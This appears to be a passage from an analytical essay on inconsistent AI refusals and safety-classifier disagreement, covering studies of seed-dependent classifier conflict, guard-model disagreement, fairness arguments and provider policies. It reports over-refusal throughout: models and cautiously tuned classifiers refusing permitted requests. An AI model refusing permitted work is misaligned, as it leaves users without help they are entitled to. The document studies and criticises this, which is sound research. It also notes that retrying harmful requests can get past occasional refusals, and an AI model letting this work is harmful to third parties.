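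The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both configurations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends testing this, because even a modest remaining bias can create a false difference between nearly equal models. The assumption is likely to fail for compressed models, since the versions that lost refusals in Kadadekar's study also worded the remaining ones in more varied ways. The largest reported loss for a GPTQ version was 68 points on the study's main measure, but no GPTQ version changed by more than 51 points under the judge's labels.

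### A minimum standard for claiming a flip

To claim that a single request flipped, a researcher needs two replies that differ in the help they give, not only in their wording or labels. At least two people who don't know which configuration wrote which reply should agree that one refuses and the other helps, under a rule written in advance. A claim about a flip rate needs more:

- The study reports the rate with partial answers counted each way, and the share of requests that received both a clear refusal and a full answer.
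- The judge labels identical replies more than once, and the study reports how often its labels differ.
- People check a random sample from each configuration, including pairs whose text changed but whose label did not.

Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and checking about 100 replies by hand for any new attack or defence. A sample that size is enough to detect a judge that errs as often as WildGuard did on jailbreaks, but not to verify a very low flip rate. If people check 100 pairs whose labels did not change and find no hidden flips, the true share of hidden flips could still be about 3%. Ruling out a rate as low as Kadadekar's 0.16% would take about 1,900 pairs, although the checkers could skip pairs with identical text.

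## Safety classifiers and the groups that bear the conflict

Researchers use models such as WildGuard to label replies, and companies run similar models, called guard models, inside their products. A labelling error that would distort a statistic in a study can block someone's request in a product. *TRACE* (2026) explains that guards such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can check the user's prompt and the chat model's reply, and that they return a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". If the operator blocks everything labelled unsafe, the user sees a refusal even when the chat model would have helped every time.

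Users usually can't tell which part of the system refused their request. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4 Sonnet and found systematic differences on biology requests. It attributes the differences mainly to a separate classifier that Anthropic ran with Opus, and many of the refusals were false positives.

Many safety classifiers score a text and flag it if the score is above a threshold. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) inferred from the outputs that Mistral's moderation service flagged texts scoring above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. When a prompt scores close to the threshold, a small difference in the classifier's weights can change the decision.

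Asking again helps less when a classifier blocks a prompt than when the chat model refuses it. The classifier scores the prompt without random sampling, so it normally makes the same decision each time. Any randomness came earlier, when the developer trained the classifier, and it affects everyone who sends that prompt. A classifier that filters replies can still make different decisions, because the chat model's replies to the same prompt vary.

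### Forty classifiers from one recipe

Gomez and colleagues conducted the founding study of this problem in 2024, using classifiers that flag toxic posts rather than requests to a chatbot. They took the most accurate of eight popular toxicity classifiers as their reference. They then fine-tuned its base model, which has about 355 million parameters, 40 times on the same 4,601 texts from the ToxiGen dataset, changing only the training seed. Of the 40 resulting models, 35 fell within the tolerance. They repeated the experiment with a model of about 124 million parameters, fine-tuning it 20 times on 100,000 online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, and kept 16 of the resulting models.

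For four sets of test texts, the table shows how often at least two of the competing models conflicted (the arbitrariness rate) and how often a randomly chosen pair conflicted (pairwise disagreement).

| Test texts | ToxiGen models: arbitrariness rate | ToxiGen models: pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw models: arbitrariness rate | Jigsaw models: pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
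| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 34.4% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateXplain | 31.9% | 8.4% | 26.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues summarize this by saying that the label can change with the seed for about 30% of texts. The gap between 34.2% and 23.9% is partly due to there being more ToxiGen models. The two sets have much closer rates of pairwise disagreement.

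On most disputed texts, a large majority of the models agreed. Two ToxiGen models disagreed on about 24% of these texts on average (8.3/34.2), roughly the rate that results when five of the 35 models disagree with the other 30. A company that trained a single model with this recipe would usually get the majority's decision.

On ToxiGen's own test texts, two models shared about three-quarters of their errors on average, so most of the errors were not arbitrary either. The models were 85% accurate on average, so two models' error rates add up to about 30%. They disagreed on 6.8% of texts, and in each of those exactly one model was wrong. Both models were therefore wrong on about (30 − 6.8)/2 = 11.6% of texts, compared with the roughly 15% that each got wrong in total.

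The 34% figure probably overstates the conflict in ordinary traffic, because researchers designed these datasets to challenge classifiers. On DynaHate, the reference model was right 58.1% of the time, compared with about 56% for answering "not toxic" to everything. Across all 20 Jigsaw models, the arbitrariness rate was only 4.7% on Wikipedia comments that were part of their training data. The exact tolerance hardly matters, since admitting all 40 ToxiGen models raised the rate by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points on each dataset.

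### Equal accuracy, unequal conflict

Gomez and colleagues also compared texts by the group they target. The size of the gap between groups depended heavily on the models and the texts. The ToxiGen models had an arbitrariness rate of 35% on anti-LGBTQ texts and about 30% on misogynistic or misandrist ones. The Jigsaw models conflicted on racist texts more than twice as often as on misogynistic or misandrist ones. In one large dataset, the rates were 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist statements.

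These figures describe whom a text is about, not who wrote it. Conflict can harm a group by leaving abuse online or by removing posts in which its members use a slur among themselves.

Checking each classifier's accuracy by group would not reveal whether classifiers conflict more often on texts about one group than another. Suppose five classifiers each label 100 texts about group A and 100 about group B, and 50 texts in each set are toxic. Every classifier makes ten errors per group, flagging five harmless texts and missing five toxic ones.

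| | Texts about group A | Texts about group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each classifier | 90% | 90% |
| Where the errors fall | all five err on the same ten texts | each errs on a different ten texts |
| Arbitrariness rate | 0% | 50% |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0% | 20% |

An audit of any one classifier would find the same accuracy, false alarm rate and missed abuse rate for both groups. But the decisions on half of the texts about group B depend on which classifier the company happened to train. After each retraining, group B's errors fall on different texts, while group A's stay on the same ones.

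A group can also face serious bias without any conflict, as would happen if all five classifiers wrongly flagged the same 30 texts about a third group.

Some of the inequality that Gomez and colleagues found may arise because some groups' texts are harder to classify. Classifiers can disagree more where they make more errors, and the published comparison doesn't adjust for this difference in difficulty.

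### Where human annotators agreed

Gomez and colleagues tested whether classifiers conflict only on texts that people also dispute, using two datasets that record several people's labels for the same text. They called a text clear if all its annotators agreed and unclear otherwise. The models conflicted more on unclear texts, although their training data didn't show where annotators had disagreed. But they also conflicted on many clear texts, so human disagreement doesn't explain all of the conflict.

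The definition of "clear" is generous because a text with only one annotator counts automatically, and one of the two datasets includes such texts. The other dataset is a stronger test because each of its Wikipedia comments has at least eight annotators.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts disagreements over safety labels into slips, unclear policies and differing values. People who disagree because a policy is unclear or their values differ can argue about which label is right, but a difference between training seeds gives no reason to prefer either label.

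Newer models seem to conflict mostly on posts that people also find hard. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested how current models apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. On posts that had faced moderation, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had an agreement score of 0.78, on a scale similar to kappa. When models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. Human annotators compared the conflicting decisions, and their agreement on which was right had a kappa of only 0.27.

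### Disagreement among current guards

Nobody appears to have repeated the 40-seed experiment with a current guard model. Later studies compare guards from different developers, so the disagreements they find can reflect both chance and deliberate differences in policy.

How well such guards agree depends on the replies they judge. On 200 replies to plainly harmful requests, Xu and colleagues found that WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 agreed 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests chat models that draw on retrieved documents, found kappas of 0.47 to 0.66 among Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The three guards flagged similar shares of replies (14%, 17% and 20%) but were sensitive to different kinds of harm.

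Agreement was even lower on ordinary web text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard on about 308,000 sentences from documents that mention people's gender or origin. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

Differences in policy explain at least part of this. On sentences that simpler toxicity filters had passed, 69% of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also describes safety policies as inconsistent across guards and benchmarks. An operator who switches guards may not know which policy the new one applies.

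Even successive versions of one guard can often disagree. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on violations of policies from several domains. On violations of the EU's data-protection law, Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 24.5% and Llama Guard 4 caught 3.4%. Upgrading from version 2 to version 4 would change the decision on at least 56.8% of these texts. But the share of social media violations caught rose from 36.3% to 54.8% between the same two versions.

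Among current guards, the best candidates for competing models are Qwen3Guard 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, both covered in *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026). Averaged over 13 datasets, they were 68% and 69% accurate, had false-alarm rates of 7% and 6%, and missed 46% and 49% of the texts they should have flagged. With these averages, the two guards could conflict on anywhere from 1% to 63% of texts. Faulkner and colleagues also point out that operators often can't check whether a guard was right, because privacy rules stop them from reading users' prompts. Operators could still count automatically how often two guards disagree, without anyone reading the prompts.

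### Flagged more often or decided inconsistently

Stranisci and colleagues also report how often each guard flagged sentences about different groups. They interpret the higher rates for transgender people, women and Central Americans as evidence that these systems suppress mentions of marginalized groups. The rates also limit how often two guards can disagree about whether to flag a sentence. The share of sentences on which they disagree is at least the difference between their flag rates. It is at most the sum of those rates or the sum of the two shares left unflagged, whichever is smaller.

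| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 flags | Qwen3Guard flags | Possible conflict between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 68.3% | 30.2–93.6% |
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 43.6% | 22.1–65.1% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 37.9% | 31.4–44.4% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 98.7% | 2.8–5.4% |

The two guards flagged nearly every sentence about Central America, so they almost never disagreed about those sentences. They flagged far fewer of the sentences about Western Europe but disagreed on at least 31% of all the sentences about that region. A group can therefore have by far the highest flag rate and the least conflict. This result depends on which guards are compared, though. MD-Judge flagged only 65.9% of the Central American sentences, so it disagreed with Qwen3Guard on at least 33% of them.

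The flag rates require careful interpretation because this comparison used only sentences that at least one of four toxicity filters had already flagged. A blocklist of sexual words had flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America, so sexual vocabulary may explain the guards' labels better than the mention of the region does.

Two human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guard-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. The sample was chosen to include many cases on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators judged whether to remove the text, not whether a chatbot should respond to it.

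Fasching and Lelkes found nearly the opposite pattern across groups from the one Gomez and colleagues found. They used templates to build more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups and scored them with seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several dedicated moderation services. Scores varied least for sentences about sexual orientation (a standard deviation of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1), gender (0.22) and race (0.23), and most for those about education and interest groups (both 0.31). For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.42 in OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 in Mistral's.

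The two findings can both be right. Platforms' hate-speech rules commonly protect race and sexual orientation, so different companies' systems are more likely to agree on those groups than on groups defined by education or interests. The models in the 2024 study shared the same training examples, so their conflict came from the seed. Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, and the average score was 0.82 for sexual orientation but 0.50 for interest groups.

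### Whether chat refusals flip more for some people

There is some direct evidence that stability varies by topic. In Larsen's repeated runs of Llama 3.1 8B, responses to copyright requests were far less stable than responses to requests about hacking or self-harm.

The evidence on dialects, languages and user groups concerns how often models refuse, not how often nearly equivalent configurations answer the same request differently. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3 8B that responded to a harmless statement about the speaker's Jewish heritage by refusing to say anything discriminatory. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that adding signs of a speaker's ethnicity changed models' hate-speech labels,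 more often for some ethnicities than others. The input differs in all three cases, so the results point to ordinary bias.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) separated what users say about themselves from how they write. They gave Gemma 3 12B about 2,200 sentence openings to complete under six user profiles. Telling the model that the user was Black raised the chance of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with saying the user was white. Writing the instruction in African American English instead removed nearly all of that difference.

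Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 replies as refusals, but very few were on safety grounds. Only 38 cited a policy or openly declined. The other 1,705 avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. The model avoided the task 630 times when the prompt described the user as Black and 95 times when the prompt used standard English and gave no identity.

On 706 sentence openings, the model completed the task for some profiles and not for others. Haq and Saldías attribute these differences to the stated identity. Judging by the totals, however, they appear to have collected only one reply for each combination of opening and profile, so random sampling could account for some of the differences.

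Those totals don't determine how often the model would give conflicting replies to a repeated request. The 630 replies are about 29% of the openings. Two replies to the same opening would never conflict if the model avoided the same openings every time, but would conflict about 41% of the time if every opening had the same 29% chance of being avoided. For the profile with no stated identity, the corresponding range is 0% to 8%. Finding the true values would require several replies to each opening under each profile, and nobody appears to have done this for dialects, languages or user groups.

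## When an arbitrary refusal is unfair

Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for, although the provider's policy allows the question. The owner can object that the policy entitled them to an answer, and this complaint would be valid even if the model refused everyone. If another shop owner sent the same words and got an answer, the refused owner can also object to being treated differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes non-comparative complaints, like the first, from comparative ones, like the second. Only the comparative complaint requires evidence that runs or configurations respond differently to the same request.

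### Treating like cases alike

The comparative complaint rests on the principle that decision-makers should treat like cases alike. People are alike in some respects and different in others, and the purpose of the decision determines which respects count. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) give the example of a tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well. They are alike for a company hiring widget makers but not for a men's basketball team. If the company's algorithm selects the woman and rejects the man, it does its job less well than it could. Creel and Hellman think this is frustrating for him but not a moral wrong.

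Conflicting refusals largely avoid the problem of deciding which cases are alike. The two requests match character for character, so no policy can distinguish them unless the model has other information about the users.

The principle might instead require a decision-maker to apply its rule consistently. Creel and Hellman expect algorithms to meet this requirement, because an algorithm gives the same result for the same input. But a chat model that samples its replies can answer the same request differently each time. Creel and Hellman allow for algorithms with random steps, which they call reproducible "at a higher level of abstraction". On that description, the model's rule might be to refuse this request 40% of the time, and it applies the rule equally to both shop owners. The owners had the same chance of an answer, but that is a good defence only if the provider has a reason to decide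 by chance instead of answering both.

A provider could also treat shop owners alike by refusing them all, but this would wrong more of them under its own policy.

When models trained with different seeds give conflicting answers, each user still uses only the model the developer deployed. One seed might produce a model that helps the shop owner and refuses a locksmith, and another seed might do the reverse. According to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), choosing among equally good models usually pits similar individuals against each other. The developer favours one of them without knowing it.

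### The judge who flips coins

Gomez and colleagues compare each of their toxicity classifiers to a judge who rules on whether a post stays online. The classifiers are about equally accurate and disagree only because of their training seeds. They liken this to a judge who decides the disputed cases by flipping a coin. They then test this kind of moderation against the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 member countries.

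Article 19 of the covenant protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information". A state may restrict it only by law and only where necessary for certain aims, such as protecting other people's rights or national security. Gomez and colleagues conclude that restrictions depending on a random seed violate free expression, because a seed is not a legal rule. They would not object on this ground if the same conflicts came from clear and explainable differences in judgement.

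Gomez and colleagues make a stricter argument about discrimination. The covenant guarantees equal protection, and their classifiers gave conflicting results more often on texts about some groups than others. The researchers consider this difference discriminatory even if someone could explain it.

The argument for fair procedure is based on the right to free expression in Article 19 and the right to a fair hearing in Article 14. Restrictions on speech should be impartial, open to challenge and based on rules. A decision made by chance fails this standard even when the result is correct. It is also hard to challenge, because nobody can tell that a decision was arbitrary by examining a single model.

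The part of Article 19 about seeking and receiving information fits a chatbot user's question. But declining to supply information that the user may find elsewhere is different from removing what someone has said, as a moderator does. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the covenant mainly binds states, but argue that it reaches companies indirectly through laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act. The moral case against a chatbot provider is therefore stronger than the legal one. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) states the moral concern without relying on a treaty, listing the lack of a justification for a negative decision among the risks to individuals.

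A training seed differs from the judge's coin because a single toss decides for everybody. The odds are also rarely even, since a large majority of the classifiers agreed on most disputed texts. A chat model that samples its replies is closer to the judge because it makes a new toss for each request. But if it refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, the refusals are explained by its safety training, and only the exception is due to chance. The objection is strongest when the odds are close to even.

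Gomez and colleagues add that correcting an error elsewhere does not make a model's harm to one person less severe. Even if compressing a model removes as many refusals as it adds, the operator still owes the newly refused users a reason.

### One refusal and the same refusal everywhere

Creel and Hellman reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a single decision. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary", including unpredictable and unconstrained by rules. In the sense they find most plausible, a decision-maker acts arbitrarily when it uses a method that serves its own aims less well than it could. A rejected borrower who complains of this is in effect claiming that the lender has a duty to serve its own interests, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty. On their view, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but that alone does not wrong the other applicants.

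Other rights can change this. An employer who announces criteria may have promised to follow them, or applicants may have spent time relying on the announcement. Creel and Hellman doubt that reliance alone is usually enough, though. Courts have a separate duty to decide criminal cases accurately. Racial discrimination wrongs people whether or not it is arbitrary.

The exception for announced criteria matters because some developers publish policies for their models. Such a policy doesn't guarantee that every reply will be correct, but a customer who paid for a service because of it has some basis for complaint. If no policy settles whether the model should answer, as may be true of Jordan's question about complacent advertising agencies, Creel and Hellman's argument implies that a single arbitrary refusal wrongs nobody.

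Creel and Hellman judge arbitrary rules differently when many institutions apply the same one. Someone misjudged by one employer's algorithm can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use that algorithm, that person loses access to most jobs. Exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even if a rule helps employers, that may not be enough to justify the exclusion. They say that how serious the exclusion is depends on how much of a field the rule covers and how important the opportunity is. Having several vendors may not help, because algorithms trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

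By this standard, the refusals that flip most often may not be the most serious. If a refusal depends on the sampling seed, a user can get past it by asking again. Asking again doesn't help when the refusal arose by chance in pretraining and recurs in every product built on the model. Such a refusal may never flip, yet it is closer to the systemic exclusion that Creel and Hellman describe.

Creel and Hellman even recommend randomness as a remedy. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One classifier wrongly rejects only Juan, and another only Alice. If every employer uses the same classifier, either Juan or Alice never gets an interview. If each employer picks a classifier at random, both have a chance. They favour choosing among whole classifiers because each selection then has a reason, namely that some classifier rated the applicant among the best. Sampling from one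 chat model makes a refusal less permanent but doesn't provide that kind of reason.

### Whether another model would help

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) treats algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models or data, as a severe bottleneck. In *From Decisions to Multiplicity*, Ganesh (2026) warns that the risk of uniform outcomes grows when everyone relies on a few model providers. But if models give conflicting answers as often as research on multiplicity suggests, a person refused by one should often be able to get help from another.

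Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested both accounts on 50 language models, including leading commercial models and open models with 1 to 141 billion parameters. Each model made predictions on six tasks under four variations of the prompt. The results fell between the two extremes. The models resembled one another, but a person rarely received an unfavourable prediction from all of them. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions somewhat more varied.

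These were prediction tasks, so they don't show how often all chatbots refuse the same question. The best comparison for refusals is the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, in which one leading model refused almost nothing and another refused almost everything. A biologist refused by one of those models could probably get an answer from another.

Models can agree for reasons other than monoculture. If every model refuses to help build a bomb, the likely reason is that the request is harmful. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) finds that estimated monoculture can almost disappear depending on which models and test items analysts include and how much agreement they expect from independent models. To find shared mistakes in refusals, an evaluator should therefore look for more agreement than each request's harmfulness would predict.

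Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one, whether the firms share an algorithm or each use their own. Variety would give each candidate more chances if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but Hedden and Raghavan answer that this assumes variety creates jobs. They concede that a shared algorithm probably would exclude more people where one person's success doesn't use up a place. For example, every film award could go to the same actor.

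The defence of monoculture in hiring doesn't carry over to refusals, because a chatbot isn't limited to a fixed number of answers. It accepts or refuses each request separately, much as in the fixed-score case. Suppose three models each wrongly refuse 10% of permitted requests. If they all make the same mistakes, a user can't get an answer from any of them on 10% of these requests, compared with 0.1% if their mistakes are independent.

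Variety similarly helps people who make harmful requests. If three models each answer 10% of such requests and their mistakes are independent, about 27% of the requests get an answer from at least one model, compared with 10% if the models make identical mistakes.

Variety also favours people who can keep trying. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about job applications, since wealthier candidates can usually send more. Someone whose employer allows only one AI assistant benefits little if others would answer differently.

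### Lotteries for something that is not scarce

If chance sometimes makes an allocation fairer, it might also excuse a model that answers some users and refuses others. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its argument on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a person's entitlement to a good on grounds of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either outright overrides the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome would also hold a lottery when the claims are slightly unequal, with better odds for the person with the stronger claim.

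The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could give the good to someone with a far weaker claim. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving part of the supply to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots among those near the cut-off. In one test, they used Swiss data to allocate help to jobseekers at risk of staying unemployed for at least a year. They drew lots for about a third of the places, among people on whom retrained versions of the predictive model disagreed. The share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed for at least a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

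Hedden and Raghavan aren't convinced that unequal claims call for a lottery. Even if such claims do, a lottery with the wrong odds can be less fair than no lottery. If the fair chances are 90% and 10%, giving the good outright to the stronger claimant comes closer to those chances than a coin toss does. A chat model's odds of refusing come from its scores and temperature, and nobody sets them to match the strength of users' claims.

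The larger difficulty is that information, unlike kidneys, isn't scarce. A lottery is meant for cases where the decision-maker cannot satisfy every claim. A provider can answer both shop owners, so leaving the result to chance deprives one of them without helping the other. Jain and colleagues themselves reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant separately. Deciding whether a policy permits a request is similar. A lottery makes more sense for something that is limited, such as staff time for reviewing disputed refusals.

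Jain and colleagues also argue from uncertainty. A fixed rule based on uncertain predictions makes the same mistakes about the same people every time, and randomness spreads the mistakes around. This could apply to a request that a provider doesn't know how to judge. But suppose that answering would bring an expected benefit B to users and an expected harm H to others. If the model answers with probability q, then

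expected value = q × (B − H)

The value is highest when the model always answers if B is larger than H, and when it always refuses if H is larger. A mixture can't do better than the better of these two rules, and a provider that doesn't know which is better still gains nothing on average by mixing them. The formula also overstates the value of mixtures when information can spread, because once one user has a dangerous method and shares it, refusing the next user protects few people.

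A provider could have a reason to vary its answers if it learned from the results. Hedden and Raghavan consider the failure to explore alternatives perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. But exploration requires recording what happened after each choice, and a provider that doesn't know its refusals vary can't do that.

### Three kinds of request

What is wrong with a flip depends on what the model should have done.

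| Request | Main objection | At stake for the user | At stake for third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful, sometimes answered | The answers put people in danger | Nothing the user was entitled to | Possibly serious harm from a single answer |
| Clearly permitted, sometimes refused | The provider departs from its own policy | Lost time, or help that the user needed | Usually little, unless the user was trying to help someone |
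| Borderline, with either answer defensible | Users get different treatment for no reason | Help that others received | A small or uncertain risk |

A user who is refused an email that impersonates a bank can't fairly complain that the model wrote one for somebody else. The people the email might deceive do have a complaint, which would be stronger if the model answered every time. Even a low failure rate gives them little protection. If the model answers 2% of the time and each try is independent, someone who sends the request 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Creel and Hellman's worry about exclusion doesn't apply here, because every provider should refuse this request from everyone.

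When a request is permitted, a more unfair model can do less total harm. A model that refuses half the time treats users unequally, but it helps more of them than one that always refuses, and the rest can try again. That option is of little use to someone who takes the refusal as final or needs the answer urgently. For example, GPT-OSS-20B was split between answering and refusing when asked what might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. Someone who asks this to protect a relative may not think to repeat the question after a refusal, and the relative could come to harm as a result.

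In the borderline case, nobody can say the model gave the wrong answer. Creel and Hellman would see nothing wrong with a single refusal, while Gomez and colleagues would object because chance alone decided it. The objection seems weak when little is at stake, as with the advertising agencies, but it is stronger when the answer matters to the user and the provider could easily have chosen a rule. Inconsistency also does little for third parties, since a copyright holder gains almost nothing from a refusal if the next request may be granted.

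A provider can be consistent without following the same rule as other providers. If one always answers a borderline request and another always refuses it, each can give its users a reason, and people refused by one can use the other. For clearly harmful requests, these differences are dangerous because people can get whatever the most permissive provider allows.

### Human decisions vary too

A librarian might answer a question that a colleague would decline, or that she would decline on a bad day. Jain and colleagues point out that even highly trained judges often disagree with each other about the same case, and with their own earlier decisions in similar ones. So a provider isn't acting unfairly merely because its model isn't perfectly consistent. If the model's responses to borderline requests vary no more than those of careful people, it may treat users no worse than the people it replaces.

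But human inconsistency isn't necessarily fair. Jain and colleagues reject it as a substitute for a deliberate lottery because social biases concentrate bad outcomes on marginalized groups. Human judges who disagree may also be interpreting the law differently, and they can explain and defend their interpretations, whereas a different training seed is not a reason for a different answer. Models can also disagree where people agree, as the classifiers in the 2024 study did on many texts that all the annotators had labelled the same way.

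Human variation also leaves people with alternatives. As Creel and Hellman note, a single algorithm can replace thousands of human decision-makers, each with their own good and bad criteria. Someone rejected because of one manager's quirk can try another manager, but someone rejected because of a quirk in a widely used model will encounter the same quirk in other products that use it.

The fact that people are inconsistent too is the weakest excuse for an arbitrary refusal when the provider could have found the problem in advance. Before release, a provider can ask a model the same question a hundred times without the model remembering its earlier answers, which is impossible with a librarian. If the request is clearly permitted, the provider also already knows that the model should comply.

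## Who can answer for an arbitrary refusal

The refusal the shop owner sees is the result of several steps. The provider writes a policy, trains a model to follow it, tests the result, and chooses settings and filters for the live service, which then samples a single reply. Different teams, and often different companies, control these steps. Each can do its part properly without anyone noticing that the finished service refuses a permitted question four times out of ten.

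### What a written policy commits the provider to

A user can cite a published policy when contesting a refusal. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, OpenAI said it wanted the section on safety limits to cover every reason its models should refuse. By that standard, a refusal for any other reason is a fault. OpenAI also endorsed letting people explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions", though it probably meant unjustified rules rather than chance refusals.

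The company promises less about what its models do. In March 2026, OpenAI described the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of current behaviour. It gave four reasons why its models fall short: training can lag behind new rules, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, it can't cover every situation, and a model can apply what it learned in unintended ways. These reasons explain why a model might handle some kind of request badly, but not why it would answer a request correctly and refuse the same request a minute later.

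OpenAI also released a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. This broad coverage helps find rules that a model tends to break, but finding requests that are sometimes answered and sometimes refused requires many replies to the same prompt.

The October 2026 revision, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organizes the guidance around five values and relies more on models to judge well where their instructions don't address the situation. OpenAI had argued in March that specific rules reduce variation across similar prompts, so this change could make borderline decisions less predictable. But Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice, so the effect may be small. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples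 have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases, where refusals tend to conflict. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

The Spec divides responsibility among three parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets limits and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work. Sometimes none of the three is clearly responsible for a flip. For example, a model may always refuse a borderline request at temperature 0 but answer it almost half the time once a developer sets the temperature to 1.0. The developer may not know that the request is borderline, and OpenAI doesn't know which temperature the developer will choose.

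Users of such a product may also learn less about it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for instance through system messages. The company encourages developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to.

### From the safety test to the live service

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organizations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has separate classifiers that look for risky requests. When they detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and put the share of affected sessions below 5%. It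 acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

The 5% is an average across very different users. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist may have been switched to the older model in most sessions, while many other people never were. Anthropic can defend the choice of topics and the cautious threshold, but it would have more trouble explaining why one harmless question scored just above the threshold and a similar one just below.

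Rerouting also makes it harder to trace a refusal to one model. Suppose Fable 5 would refuse a request 5% of the time and Opus 4.8 would refuse it 30% of the time. If an updated classifier starts to flag the request and reroute it to Opus 4.8, the user's chance of a refusal rises sixfold, although neither chat model has changed. Separate tests of the two models would not detect the increase.

Anthropic later changed both parts of this arrangement. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By the time Anthropic published *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5. The June figure therefore describes the service at launch and may not apply to the service under the same name a few months later.

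The outcome also depends on how the developer built the product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to plan for refusals and for retries on another Claude model. So a flagged request could get an answer from the older model in one product but only a refusal in another, where the developer hadn't set up a retry.

Published tests do not always use the configuration that customers get. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to the fallback model, Opus 4.8. This is a sensible way to test whether Fable 5 itself helps attackers, and Anthropic disclosed the setting. But the results don't show what an ordinary user would have received from Opus 4.8.

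In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. These low rates are compatible with the warning about harmless requests if they include only refusals that the model writes, but users encounter the model and the classifiers together.

Readers can judge whether a published refusal rate applies to the service they use only if they know the number of replies per prompt, the temperature, the numerical precision, the serving software and whether the classifiers were on. Any of these can change which requests get a refusal. Reflection's report on its Beam model gives separate refusal rates for three levels of precision, so this kind of disclosure is feasible.

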